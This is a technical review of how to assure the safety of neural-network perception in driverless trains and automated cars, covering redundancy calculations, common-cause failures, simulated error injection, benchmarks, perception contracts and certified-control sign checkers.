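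Sensor and voter faults contribute almost nothing, so the formula reduces to nearly the product of the two miss probabilities. The researchers conclude from published results that both types of classifier currently miss at least 2% of obstacles. They use 4% for each, which gives the module a miss probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. They assume two demands in 24 hours, counting both obstacles and periods of degraded camera images, so a single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from these inputs, but both values are far above the target.

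The full system therefore has three modules, with different training and different image processing software. A second voter stops the train unless all three report a clear track. The hazard rate becomes

h = (2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times below the target. All six channels have to miss the same obstacle before the system does. If they really are independent, each could miss as many as 10% of obstacles and the system would still meet SIL 3.

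Gleirscher and colleagues limit their conclusion to trains running at up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. A longer report from the Bremen group, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), adds that the argument may not hold for trains carrying dangerous goods, which a driver would have to control or supervise. It also considers metros certifiable, but not high-speed passenger trains at GoA4.

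The formula does not include speed or distance. By the European Railway Agency's method, a 600 m freight train can need more than 2 km to stop from 100 km/h, so the assumed 4% would have to hold for obstacles that far away. The formula also combines the 4%, which applies to single images, with the two demands a day, which are whole encounters. The cameras record many images during each encounter, so the result also depends on how long misses persist.

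A voter that brakes when any channel reports an obstacle also brakes on every channel's false alarms. The following table assumes that the channels err independently and that each one misses 1% of obstacles and reports an obstacle in 2% of images of a clear track.

| Voting rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 2% |
| Two channels, brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 4% |
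| Two channels, brake only if both do | 2% | 0.04% |
| Three channels, brake if at least two do | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Six channels, brake if any does | 10⁻¹⁰% | 11% |

Authors use terms such as "two out of two" with opposite meanings, so these terms are no substitute for stating the rule. No railway could accept a false alarm in 11% of images. Engineers could require an alarm to last for several images before the train brakes, but this would delay braking and discard some brief detections of real obstacles. Thomas and Conrad include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among their safety goals, but the published hazard rate does not cover it.

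### Measuring the miss rate of a single network

The 4% in the freight train model is an assumption, which a developer would have to replace with a measurement. Peleska and colleagues calculate how many images this takes. In the simpler of their two methods, testers draw labelled images at random, run them through the network and count the obstacles it misses. If it misses a share p̂ of n images, the upper limit for the true miss rate is

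p̂ + 1/(2n) + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z depends on the required confidence and is 3.09 for 99.9%. If the network misses about 4%, testers need 367,702 images to keep the margin above the measured value to 0.001.

The formula assumes that the images are independent and representative of what the train will encounter. Peleska and colleagues regard this assumption as the weak point, because a network may not group images as people do. A tester who picks a cow, a car and a fallen tree has chosen three kinds of obstacle, but all three may exercise the same part of the network and leave other parts untested.

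Their other method therefore uses the network's internal workings to divide all possible images into classes that the network processes in an equivalent way. Some classes lead to correct results and others to misses or false alarms. Testers then sample images until they have hit every known class at least once. The rarest classes determine how many images this takes. Calculating that number is known as the coupon collector's problem, after the number of packets a collector must buy to complete a set of coupons.

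No public collection of real obstacles on railway tracks existed when the group wrote the report, so the worked example uses invented values. It assumes ten types of obstacle with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, so testers have to find 330 classes of errors. If the network misses 2% of obstacles and these misses are spread evenly, each class of misses accounts for 0.012% of images. Testers would need 52,617 images on average to find every class at least once, and 90,000 were always enough in simulations.

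Peleska and colleagues propose five such batches, or 450,000 images in total. In the example, the measured miss rate of 2.0% then has an upper limit of 2.09% at 99.9% confidence. They also conclude that a class of errors that never appeared in the batches can account for at most about one image in 100,000. A class of that size would have about a 1% chance of appearing in none of the 450,000 images.

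That limit applies to the collection from which testers draw the images, not to the railway. If the collection has no image of an overturned trailer in snow, drawing more images will not produce one. The group expects that developers will have to generate many of the images artificially even when real collections exist, and an artificial image contains only the variations its makers thought of.

Which outputs count as errors also depends on how the rest of the system uses them. Peleska and colleagues count an obstacle as correctly detected even if the network gets its type wrong, because their train brakes for every obstacle. The Europe's Rail design reacts differently to animals and people, so mistaking a person for an animal could cause an accident there, even though Peleska and colleagues would count it as a correct detection.

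### Shared causes

Suppose two channels each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses comes from a cause that blinds both channels. If p is the miss rate of one channel, the probability that both miss is

P = βp + (1 − β)²p².

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. The first term is the probability of a common-cause failure, and it exceeds the second when β is larger than about p. The table extends this calculation to more channels, for p = 1% and a cause that affects all of them.

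| Share of misses with a common cause | Two channels | Three channels | Six channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 10⁻¹⁰% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If 5% of misses have a common cause, adding a third detection channel barely helps, and adding three more has no further benefit. Removing half of the common causes would help far more.

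The freight train model is very sensitive to the share of misses that have a common cause. At two demands a day, its target allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle in 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of cases. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, a common cause can account for at most about three in 100,000 of those misses. If it accounts for 1% of them, the hazard rate rises to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 330 times the target and nearly 100,000 times the published result. A target of 1% per demand allows a much larger share. Two channels that each miss 4% would meet it even if a fifth of their misses had a common cause.

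Some plausible common causes lie in the environment and others in the development process:

- Fog, low sun or darkness can deprive every camera of contrast at the same time.
- Training data that two networks share may contain no people lying on the track.
- Labelling instructions may tell annotators to ignore objects that are partly hidden, and every network trained on those labels learns to do so.
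- A map that places the track a metre too far to one side may lead all channels to dismiss an obstacle as lying beside the line.

Thomas and Conrad recommend checking detections against maps and satellite positioning, which can expose implausible results. But if every channel uses the same map to decide which detections to discard, this safeguard creates a new dependence between the channels, because an error in the map affects them all.

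Gleirscher and colleagues accept that bad weather affects both channels but treat it as detectable. In dense fog, successive images look identical and contain no recognisable shapes. In a snowstorm or sandstorm, they resemble random noise. The researchers expect at least one channel to detect these conditions, and the train then makes an emergency stop. Light fog is harder to detect because it can hide a person at the distance where braking must begin while leaving the nearby track clearly visible, so the images would pass such a check.

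The researchers propose a statistical test for the classifiers. An algorithm identifies which pixels each classifier needed to reach its result, and testers check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent over many images. If they are not, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The paper reports no results from this test.

The test probably does not measure whether two classifiers miss the same obstacles. Two good classifiers would both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their sets of pixels would be related even if they never missed the same obstacle. Conversely, one classifier might rely on a person's head and the other on the legs, and both could miss the person at dusk.

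Counting joint misses would test independence more directly. If two channels each miss 4% of 367,702 obstacle images, testers should find about 590 joint misses if the channels are independent and about 720 if 1% of each channel's misses have a common cause, a large enough difference to detect. For all six channels, testers would need to show that the rate of joint misses is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. That takes 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, as many as a test of the whole system. Engineers can avoid a test of that size by measuring each channel separately only if they have other reasons to accept that the channels are independent.

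Different technology is one such ground, but it cannot rule out dependence either, because some obstacles are harder to detect by any method. Suppose 90% of obstacles are easy and each channel misses 0.1% of them, while 10% are hard and each channel misses 9.1% of them. Each channel then misses 1% overall. Even if the channels fail independently on each obstacle, both miss 0.08% of all obstacles, eight times the 0.01% given by multiplying their average miss rates. Radar or lidar, which Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding, would help most if the obstacles that are hard for a camera are easy for the added sensor.

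### Speed and place on the road

Averaging over driving situations can mislead, as can averaging over easy and hard obstacles. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) divides a car journey into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it drives faster or slower than 54 km/h, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The transition rates between these states come from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads.

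When a hazard appears, the perception module either detects it at once or misses it for an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, depending on the state. Late detection can end in an accident, which the model classifies as serious if the car is moving fast and minor if it is moving slowly. To isolate the effect of perception, Popov and colleagues first assume that the car always reacts correctly to hazards it detects in time.

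They ranked driving situations by letting perception fail in only one state at a time, always with the same probability. The open road came first for fast cars and intersections first for slow ones. Exposure probably explains much of the result for fast cars, since the recordings contain 2,870 cases of a fast car starting to brake between intersections and only two of one starting to brake inside an intersection.

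With a failure probability of one in 1,000 in all states, the model gives a 0.1% chance of a serious accident and a 0.12% chance of a minor one over 9,100 hours (about a year) of continuous driving. Reducing the failure probability tenfold reduces both chances about tenfold.

These absolute figures are less reliable than the ranking. In the model, a car driving fast between intersections meets about 170 hazards an hour, because any need to brake at 2 m/s² or more counts as one. If the car spent only a tenth of its time in that state, it would overlook about 155 of these hazards in 9,100 hours, yet the model predicts only one serious accident in about 1,000 periods of that length. It therefore treats almost every overlooked hazard as harmless. Many may be, because traffic ahead often speeds up again. But Popov and colleagues had to assume values for the chance of an accident after a hazard,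 which they acknowledge may be impossible to measure accurately. In the stopped-car example of Salay and colleagues, by contrast, half a second without braking at the worst moment was enough to cause a crash.

Popov and colleagues also examined failures of the planner, including any safety monitor that supervises it. With perfect perception and a planner failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours exceeded 3%, more than ten times the figure for perception failures. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the planner. However, the planner failure rate applies for as long as a hazard lasts, whereas the perception failure probability applies once per hazard. To decide whether to improve the planner or perception first, a developer has to convert the two figures to the same unit, which requires knowing how often hazards arise, how long they last and how many of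 the overlooked ones end in a crash.

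## Simulation experiments with perception errors

Popov and colleagues had to assume how often an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, but a simulation experiment can estimate it. Researchers keep the planner fixed, alter the list of objects it receives and count the collisions. They may delete a car from the list, move it, make it appear and disappear, or deliver the list late. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the planner's response changes the speed and position of the car it controls, and therefore what that car perceives next. Feeding a recording to the same planner would show that it released the brakes, but not whether the car then hit anything.

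### Six kinds of error at one intersection

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Five other cars have the right of way and cross its path at up to 54 km/h. A simplified controller predicts when the intersection will be free and adjusts the car's speed to pass through a gap. In 9,661 runs, an added module distorted the perception output before the controller received it. The other 8,695 runs had only ordinary sensor errors.

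The following collision rates are rough values calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline | Approximate collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 | 1.3% |
| A car goes undetected | 5.2 | 6.3% |
| A whole sector of the view is blind | 4.9 | 6.0% |
| All positions rotated, as by a misaligned camera | 2.5 | 3.2% |
| A car that does not exist | 2.2 | 2.8% |
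| Late output | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| Distances too long or too short | 1.5 (not significant) | 1.9% |

These figures understate the danger of an active error, because many runs with the module switched on contained no error. For "permanent" errors, the software randomly set at the start of each run whether the error would be present throughout, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about 18% of these runs had an error, and about 4.8% of all these runs, with or without an error, ended in a collision. If the runs without an error had collisions at the baseline rate, about one in five runs with an error ended in a collision.

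For "intermittent" errors, the software made a new random draw in every processing cycle, about 70 times a second. The average share of time with an error was therefore the same as for permanent errors, but the collision rate was only about 3.0%. Permanent errors added roughly twice as many collisions to the baseline as intermittent ones. This supports the objection to treating misses as independent in the stopped-car calculation.

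The ranking in the table depends heavily on the layout of the intersection. Rotating all positions 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, but none of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. Missing or falsely detecting the first or second crossing car raised the odds five- to sixfold, while the same errors involving the third car cut them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the direction of traffic and the cars' speeds and positions.

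Nascimento and colleagues also measured the minimum distance between the automated car and other cars, and found that every type of error reduced it. This result is hard to accept as it stands. With permanent errors, the average minimum distance was 1.73 m below the baseline of 8.62 m, but an error was active in only 18% of the runs. If the runs with an active error alone caused the drop, their minimum distance would have had to fall by about 9.5 m on average, which is more than the whole baseline distance. Something else must have differed between the permanent-error runs and the baseline runs. The collision rates show no sign of this problem, because at error probabilities of 1% and 5% they did not differ significantly from the baseline.

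### Flicker and delay

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 s, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions occurred after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and the shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 s to 0.7 s.

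In stop-and-go traffic, flicker caused fewer collisions, but the cars came within 1 m of each other in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors. The experiment simulated attacks on a lidar, so it does not show how often a detector loses a vehicle for that long without an attack.

Experiments with delayed outputs found very different limits on how much delay is tolerable. With the network tested in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), collisions occurred in at most 25% of runs with an added delay of up to 0.1 s, rose sharply at 0.15 s and reached 83–100% at 0.2 s. At the intersection simulated by Nascimento and colleagues, a delay of 0.29 s had no significant effect on collisions, while 0.58 s tripled the odds of a collision. A crossing car at 54 km/h travels about 4 m in 0.29 s and 9 m in 0.58 s. The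 network in the first experiment also had to keep the car in its lane, which requires constant steering corrections and probably tolerates less delay than choosing a gap in traffic.

*SWIFT* (2026) tested the effect of delay on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, with three runs per route. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 75.6 out of 100 with a delay of 0.1 s to 50.2 with 0.5 s and 11.3 with 1 s. However, the car made each new decision only after the previous command had taken effect. With a delay of 1 s, it decided only once per second, so the lower score could reflect old information, infrequent decisions or both.

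*Beyond Planning* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of delay and update rate. It kept the delay at 0.1 s and reduced how often perception ran. When the car held its last command until the next perception result, driving performance collapsed at five results per second, but the driving score hardly changed when a fast control component kept updating the command in between. A requirement on perception speed is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies what the controller does between perception results.

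### What RAIL-BENCH measures

Developers usually compare detectors on a benchmark, which scores their outputs against labelled images without moving a vehicle. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) presents the first such benchmark suite for railways, with five challenges: detecting objects, detecting rails, marking vegetation, tracking people, and estimating the train's own motion from video.

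For object detection, the suite provides 2,500 images with seven classes: train, signal, signal pole, catenary pole (which carries the overhead wire), road vehicle, bicycle and person. For the scores below, a detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the labelled box by at least 50%. Average precision combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, over all confidence thresholds. The best of the tested detectors had an average precision of 71.2 out of 100 for people, 45.5 for road vehicles, 35.1 for signals and 15.3 for bicycles.

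Training on railway images helped even with familiar classes such as people, for which the same detector scored only 54.5 after training on a general image collection. Developers can use the benchmark to find such weaknesses quickly and compare detectors on the same images.

The score for people does not distinguish between a person on the train's own track and one waiting safely on a platform. It also leaves out distance, speed and braking curve, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the train would have stopped in time. The signal class covers only whether a light signal is present, so a detector could score perfectly without telling red from green or identifying which track the signal applies to. The object classes do not include animals or fallen rocks.

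Bätz and colleagues selected the object images individually, so the scores do not measure how many frames in a row a detector misses the same person. The tracking challenge uses continuous video, but only four sequences of 18 to 25 s, all of a train approaching a station. None of the five challenges scores how late an output arrives.

The rail detection challenge shows how much a ranking can depend on what the score measures. LineAP divides the rails into short segments and checks the position and direction of each, while ChamferAP checks whether the detector has found complete rails.

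| Rail detector | LineAP (segments) | ChamferAP (complete rails) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLinO, pretrained and fine-tuned | 59.2 | 21.5 |
| CLRNet, trained only on RAIL-BENCH | 55.8 | 35.4 |

YOLinO locates pieces of rail slightly better than CLRNet, but CLRNet is much better at finding whole rails. A train needs both abilities to identify its own track through a set of switches, so a developer who looked only at segment accuracy would choose the less suitable detector for that task.

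In *RailVQA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing decisions by asking models what a train should do in a given image or video. But a language model grades the answers, and no simulated train acts on them.

### Detector scores and driving outcomes

Researchers have tried to bring the planner into the score without running a full simulation. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score called PKL. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will drive, given the objects around it. They then ran the network twice, once with the true objects o* and once with the detector's output A(s), and compared the two predictions:

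PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | A(s)) ),

where x is the car's position and the sum runs over moments in the next few seconds. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. An invented car directly ahead changes the predicted path and raises PKL, while one in a distant parking space hardly affects it. Average precision penalises both equally.

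When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which PKL and standard scores disagreed, they sided with PKL 79% of the time. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) later found that PKL and average precision mostly agree across a whole dataset but differ at intersections, in dense traffic, at high speed, in rain and at night. For one detector, average precision was 0.49 when the car stood still and 0.51 when it moved slowly, while PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. Neither study tested whether a detector with a better PKL leads to fewer crashes.

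Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, examined this question for similar scores. They trained 16 lidar detectors and installed each in the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner. Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. They then calculated the correlation between different scores and the driving results, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

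| Score for the detector | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Change in planned path, averaged | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The standard scores did better than the two that involve the planner. One possible reason is that a change in the planned path is not always dangerous, yet moving two metres within an empty road counts the same as stopping two metres too late. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955, but lowered the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of their route.

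The results justify using average precision to screen out poor detectors, since scoring took about four minutes and a simulation took three days. They are weaker evidence for using it to choose between two good detectors. Half the detectors had completed only half their training, so the group probably varied more in quality than the candidates for a real car would. With only 16 detectors, the 95% interval around 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, which leaves the order of the scores uncertain. All the tests used one planner, and the simulator supplied the car with the location of its lane and the state of the traffic lights.

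Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, used the planner to decide where a detector should look more closely. Their software first runs the detector on a coarse image and then asks the planner what it would do if there were another object at a given position. Formally, it looks for the set

Z(S) = {x : π(S ∪ {oₓ}) ≠ π(S)},

where S is the perceived scene, π the planner's decision and oₓ an imagined object in state x, which includes its position. The software runs the detector again at higher resolution wherever such an object would change the decision. It also rechecks the detections on which the current decision rests, because a false obstacle could be causing the car to brake.

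The team compared this method with running the same detector on the whole image at three resolutions. A braking controller acted on the detections while a separate program steered. Each version drove 155 CARLA routes three times.

| Image given to the detector | Missed braking episodes per run | Needless hard braking per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 320 pixels wide | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
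| Whole image, 512 pixels wide | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| Whole image, 960 pixels wide | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| Coarse image plus selected areas | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

More pixels reduced missed braking, but the 512-pixel version had more preventable collisions than the 320-pixel version. The collision rates correspond to only about seven, eight, five and two runs out of 465, so the difference between the first two could easily be chance. Every version also braked hard unnecessarily about three or four times per run, which no passenger would tolerate. The experiment shows that choosing where to look can improve a weak detector's braking, but it provides little evidence of how a road-ready system would perform.

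### Replacing a detector while the planner stays the same

A developer who retrains a detector needs to know whether the new version works with the existing tracker and planner. There is little direct evidence on this. The experiment by Schreier and colleagues comes close to providing it, because they tested two versions of each of eight detector designs, one after 36 hours of training and one after 72. However, they report correlations across all 16 detectors, not whether driving improved with the longer-trained version of each design. Their results therefore cannot show how often a better detection score comes with worse driving.

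*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) replaced a detector with simple statistical models that imitate its errors. Some of these models appeared to fit the training data similarly well, but a planner performed differently depending on which model's outputs it used. The same could happen with two real detectors whose average scores match.

A direct test would run the old and new versions of the detector through the same scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose the old version leads to a collision in 20 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one in 15. Ten of those 15 could be scenarios that the old version handled safely. The developer would want to examine those ten before releasing the update, but the average collision rate would not reveal them.

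### Jointly trained driving systems

Some driving systems no longer pass an explicit list of objects from perception to planning. Instead, one network, or several connected ones, is trained to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or driving command. This removes the interfaces where object classes, confidence thresholds and tracker settings can conflict. The failure in Tempe, where the software discarded an object's history after its class changed, could not occur in the same form. A jointly trained network could still lose information about a pedestrian's movement, but investigators would have no sequence of class labels to check for the error.

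The network still has other interfaces, since it depends on correctly aligned sensors, timely data and, in many designs, a map or route. The delay experiments in *SWIFT* and *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* used systems of this kind. So did *Beyond Planning*, which also altered how the simulated vehicle responded to commands. With a constant steering error, a version that passed its plan to a conventional controller crashed while turning left at night. An emergency braking system or a human supervisor may still have to intervene, without an object list to explain the network's decision.

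When a neural network drives end to end from sensor data, there is no object list from which testers can delete a pedestrian. They have to alter the sensor data instead, and then cannot be sure exactly what the network failed to perceive. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that their method also suits end-to-end networks, but this is true only of networks that accept objects as input.

Developers often score jointly trained systems by comparing their planned paths with recordings of human driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on NAVSIM, which evaluates single plans, and on Bench2Drive, where the car acts on its plans. The distance between the planned and recorded paths did not predict the Bench2Drive driving score (correlation −0.36, not significant). NAVSIM's combined score, which includes safety and progress, predicted it well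 (correlation 0.90), although some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. NAVSIM's collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45, because nearly all methods scored close to the maximum.

*iPad* (2025) compared 20 training stages of one system and found that stages with better collision scores on recordings tended to drive worse in closed-loop simulation. The paper suggests this may be because the recorded road users follow their original paths whatever the car does. *RealEngine* (2025) found that scores fell by varying amounts when systems had to plan repeatedly, partly because successive plans did not match.

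These experiments compare scores and delays, so they do not show whether a jointly trained system is safer than a modular one. Philion and colleagues cited earlier work suggesting that explicit perception outputs improve driving, but that work dates from 2020 or earlier. A convincing comparison would use the same sensors, training data and routes for both systems, and include the emergency braking that either would have in a real car.

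### Realism of the errors and of other road users

Injecting an error into a simulation does not show how often that error occurs in real driving. In the intersection experiment, missing a car raised the odds of a collision far more than a late output did. Late outputs could still cause more crashes on a particular car if they were a hundred times as common as missed cars. Developers need test drives or fleet data to estimate how often each error occurs.

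The injected errors may also differ from those of a real detector. Nascimento and colleagues changed all distances in a run by the same random percentage, up to 100%. A real detector would probably make different errors for a white van and a dark motorcycle. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* cites the argument that a simulator does not need photorealistic images if it reproduces the probabilities of the errors correctly. The argument is reasonable for a planner that receives only a list of objects, but the 2021 experiment with statistical models shows how hard it is to tell whether those probabilities are reproduced well enough.

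The simulated performance of systems that drive from camera images also depends on how the simulator draws the scene. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same planner against the same backgrounds with two methods of drawing other vehicles. The planner avoided a collision in 22.2% of runs with one method and 63.0% with the other. A developer who saw only the lower figure might try to fix the planner, even though its apparent failures came largely from how the other vehicles were drawn.

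Real drivers often brake or swerve when an automated car makes a mistake, so a simulation in which they never react can exaggerate the number of collisions. A simulation can also leave out crashes that an error would cause further back in traffic. Nascimento and colleagues simulated an intersection with no car behind the automated one, so a falsely detected obstacle could never cause a rear-end collision, the most common type among Waymo's injury crashes.

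## Formal guarantees and runtime checks on perception output

Unlike a simulation, which covers only the situations that somebody runs, a proof can cover every state within a stated range. But engineers can't prove a detector correct, because nobody can define a pedestrian or a lane in terms of pixels. They instead assume a limit on the detector's error and prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the error stays within it. They then have to test whether the detector's error does stay within the limit, and they can add components that check its inputs or outputs during operation.

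### The assume-guarantee argument

Suppose a car 1.9 m wide drives in a lane 3.5 m wide. It stays between the lines as long as its centre is within 0.8 m of the lane's centre. Every 0.2 s, a camera network estimates the car's offset d from the centre, and by the next estimate the controller has removed 20% of the estimated offset. Over the same interval, wind and the slope of the road push the car sideways by up to 0.05 m. If ε is the perception error and w the sideways push, the next offset is

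d′ = d − 0.2(d + ε) + w = 0.8d − 0.2ε + w.

If d is at most 0.8 m in either direction and ε is at most 0.55 m, then d′ is at most 0.64 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.80 m. So a car that starts in the safe range is still in it after 0.2 s, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. In the worst case, the car is 0.8 m to the right, the network outputs 0.25 m, and the controller moves the car 0.05 m to the left while the wind pushes it back the same distance.

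The proof doesn't require errors to be random or independent. An error of 0.55 m can persist for the whole journey without taking the car over a line. This is a major advantage over the frame-based probability calculations, which can be badly inaccurate when misses persist.

A perception contract states such a limit in general form. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of permitted outputs, which can be larger in some states than in others. In the example, a car in the middle of the lane could tolerate a single error of 3.75 m. The contract has to meet two conditions for every state in the safe set R:

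- **Conformance:** the real module's output h(x, e) lies in M(x) under all the environmental conditions e that the contract covers.
- **Correctness:** whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its command keeps the vehicle in R.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built contracts of this kind for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They fitted the centre of each permitted set to the network's outputs in simulation, then calculated how large the set could be without endangering the vehicle. They used a program analysis tool to check the controller's code with the contract in place of the network.

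Hsieh and colleagues proved that the system is correct if the network's output meets the contract, but they only tested whether it does, because nobody fully understands how light and road surface affect the output. In some conditions, more than 90% of the outputs met the contract. The match was poor in parts of the state space, because safety required a tighter limit than the network could meet. Such mismatches show developers where to improve the network or restrict the operational design domain. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method to an aircraft landing and a drone flying through gates, and reports that the method can also identify dangerous conditions such as low sun.

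### Acting on the riskiest compatible state

A contract gives the permitted outputs for a known true state, but a moving car knows only the output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore reverses the contract and calculates which true states are compatible with an output y:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

Suppose the perception module reports a car 30 m ahead, and the contract allows true distances from 24 to 33 m for this output. The controller then acts as if the car were 24 m away. Formally, a risk function J assigns a number to each state. The software selects the compatible state in R with the highest risk and gives the controller the output that perfect perception would produce for that state.

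The paper's theorem guarantees that the vehicle stays in R under three conditions. The perception module must conform to the contract, and the controller must be safe with perfect perception. The risk function must order the states so that any command that keeps a riskier state in R also keeps a less risky one in R. If the module conforms, the true state is among the compatible states, so the selected state is at least as risky as the true one. A command that is safe for the selected state is therefore safe for the true state.

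The condition on risk suits braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 24 m also stops in time for one at 33 m. It is harder to meet for steering, because the paper's risk function assigns the same risk to a car near the left line as to one equally near the right line, even though they need opposite steering commands. If the compatible states include both sides of the lane, steering away from the wrong line could take the car out of the lane. The researchers chose the weights in the risk function by trial, which doesn't prove that the condition holds.

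The method was tested in the CARLA simulator on an adaptive cruise control system that also steers. YOLOv8n detected vehicles and LaneNet detected lanes. Three road layouts, six weather conditions and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios, all of which were safe with perfect perception. With the networks, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and the other 45, in fog and rain, ended in a collision or lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe.

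| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios before correction | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (modified) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (modified) | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to breaches of the contract. But all three controllers used the same networks, roads and weather, so the controller also made a difference. One controller may steer the car into states where the contract fits poorly, or another may recover better from a breach. Either way, developers who change the controller should check the contract again, even if they do not change the perception module.

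The corrected car took on average 2.8% longer to complete a scenario than a car with perfect perception, so the correction did not make the car safe simply by making it drive very slowly.

### When perception breaks the contract

The set of compatible states in these experiments was itself the output of a neural network, which the researchers trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving. On test data, the set included the true state in 91.2% of cases. The theorem holds only if the set always includes the true state, and it provides no weaker guarantee when the set includes it only most of the time.

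The danger of a breach depends on the vehicle's state, the direction of the error and how long it lasts. In the lane example, an error of 1 m exceeds the 0.55 m limit. If the car starts at the centre of the lane, this error moves it by at most 0.25 m in one step, which is harmless. If the error persists, the car can be over the line after five steps, or one second. If the car starts at the edge of the safe range, a single step is enough. A conformance rate alone doesn't show how much danger remains, so testers also need to record how long breaches last and where they occur.

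The car usually can't detect a breach, because it would need to know its true state. But if none of the compatible states is in R, the method has no state to select. This is an obvious warning, and the vehicle then needs a separate fallback.

Missed objects are particularly difficult to cover. A limit on distance error doesn't apply to a car that the detector fails to report. Developers could extend the contract so that "no vehicle" allows for a vehicle at any distance where the detector might miss one. In thick fog, that could include a vehicle 10 m ahead, so the controller would have to brake whenever the detector reported nothing, even on an empty road.

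### Certified control and the KI-LOK sign checker

*Certified Control* (2021) introduced a way to check a complex perception system with a much simpler monitor. The main controller, which may use neural networks, must give the monitor a certificate containing the evidence for its conclusion. The monitor does no perception of its own and only checks whether the certificate meets fixed rules, so it is small enough to verify formally.

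KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI for trains, applied this approach to signs in a shunting yard, where trains move slowly between tracks. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) describes a checker for three signs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 permit movement. All three show two semicircles and differ only in orientation (0°, 45° and 90°).

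The detector's certificate consists of the image, the reported class and the box around the sign. The checker cuts out the box and searches it for outlines with conventional image processing. It accepts the detection if it finds two separate outlines of similar size and orientation, within 18° of the angle expected for the reported class. One check takes about 0.7 ms, compared with 2 to 8 ms for the detector.

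Roßbach and Leuschel tested the checker with three sizes of the YOLOv8 detector on 28,283 images containing 43,638 signs.

| Detector | False detections, without → with checker | Correct detections, without → with checker | Share of signs found, without → with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 58% → 50% |
| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 61% → 52% |
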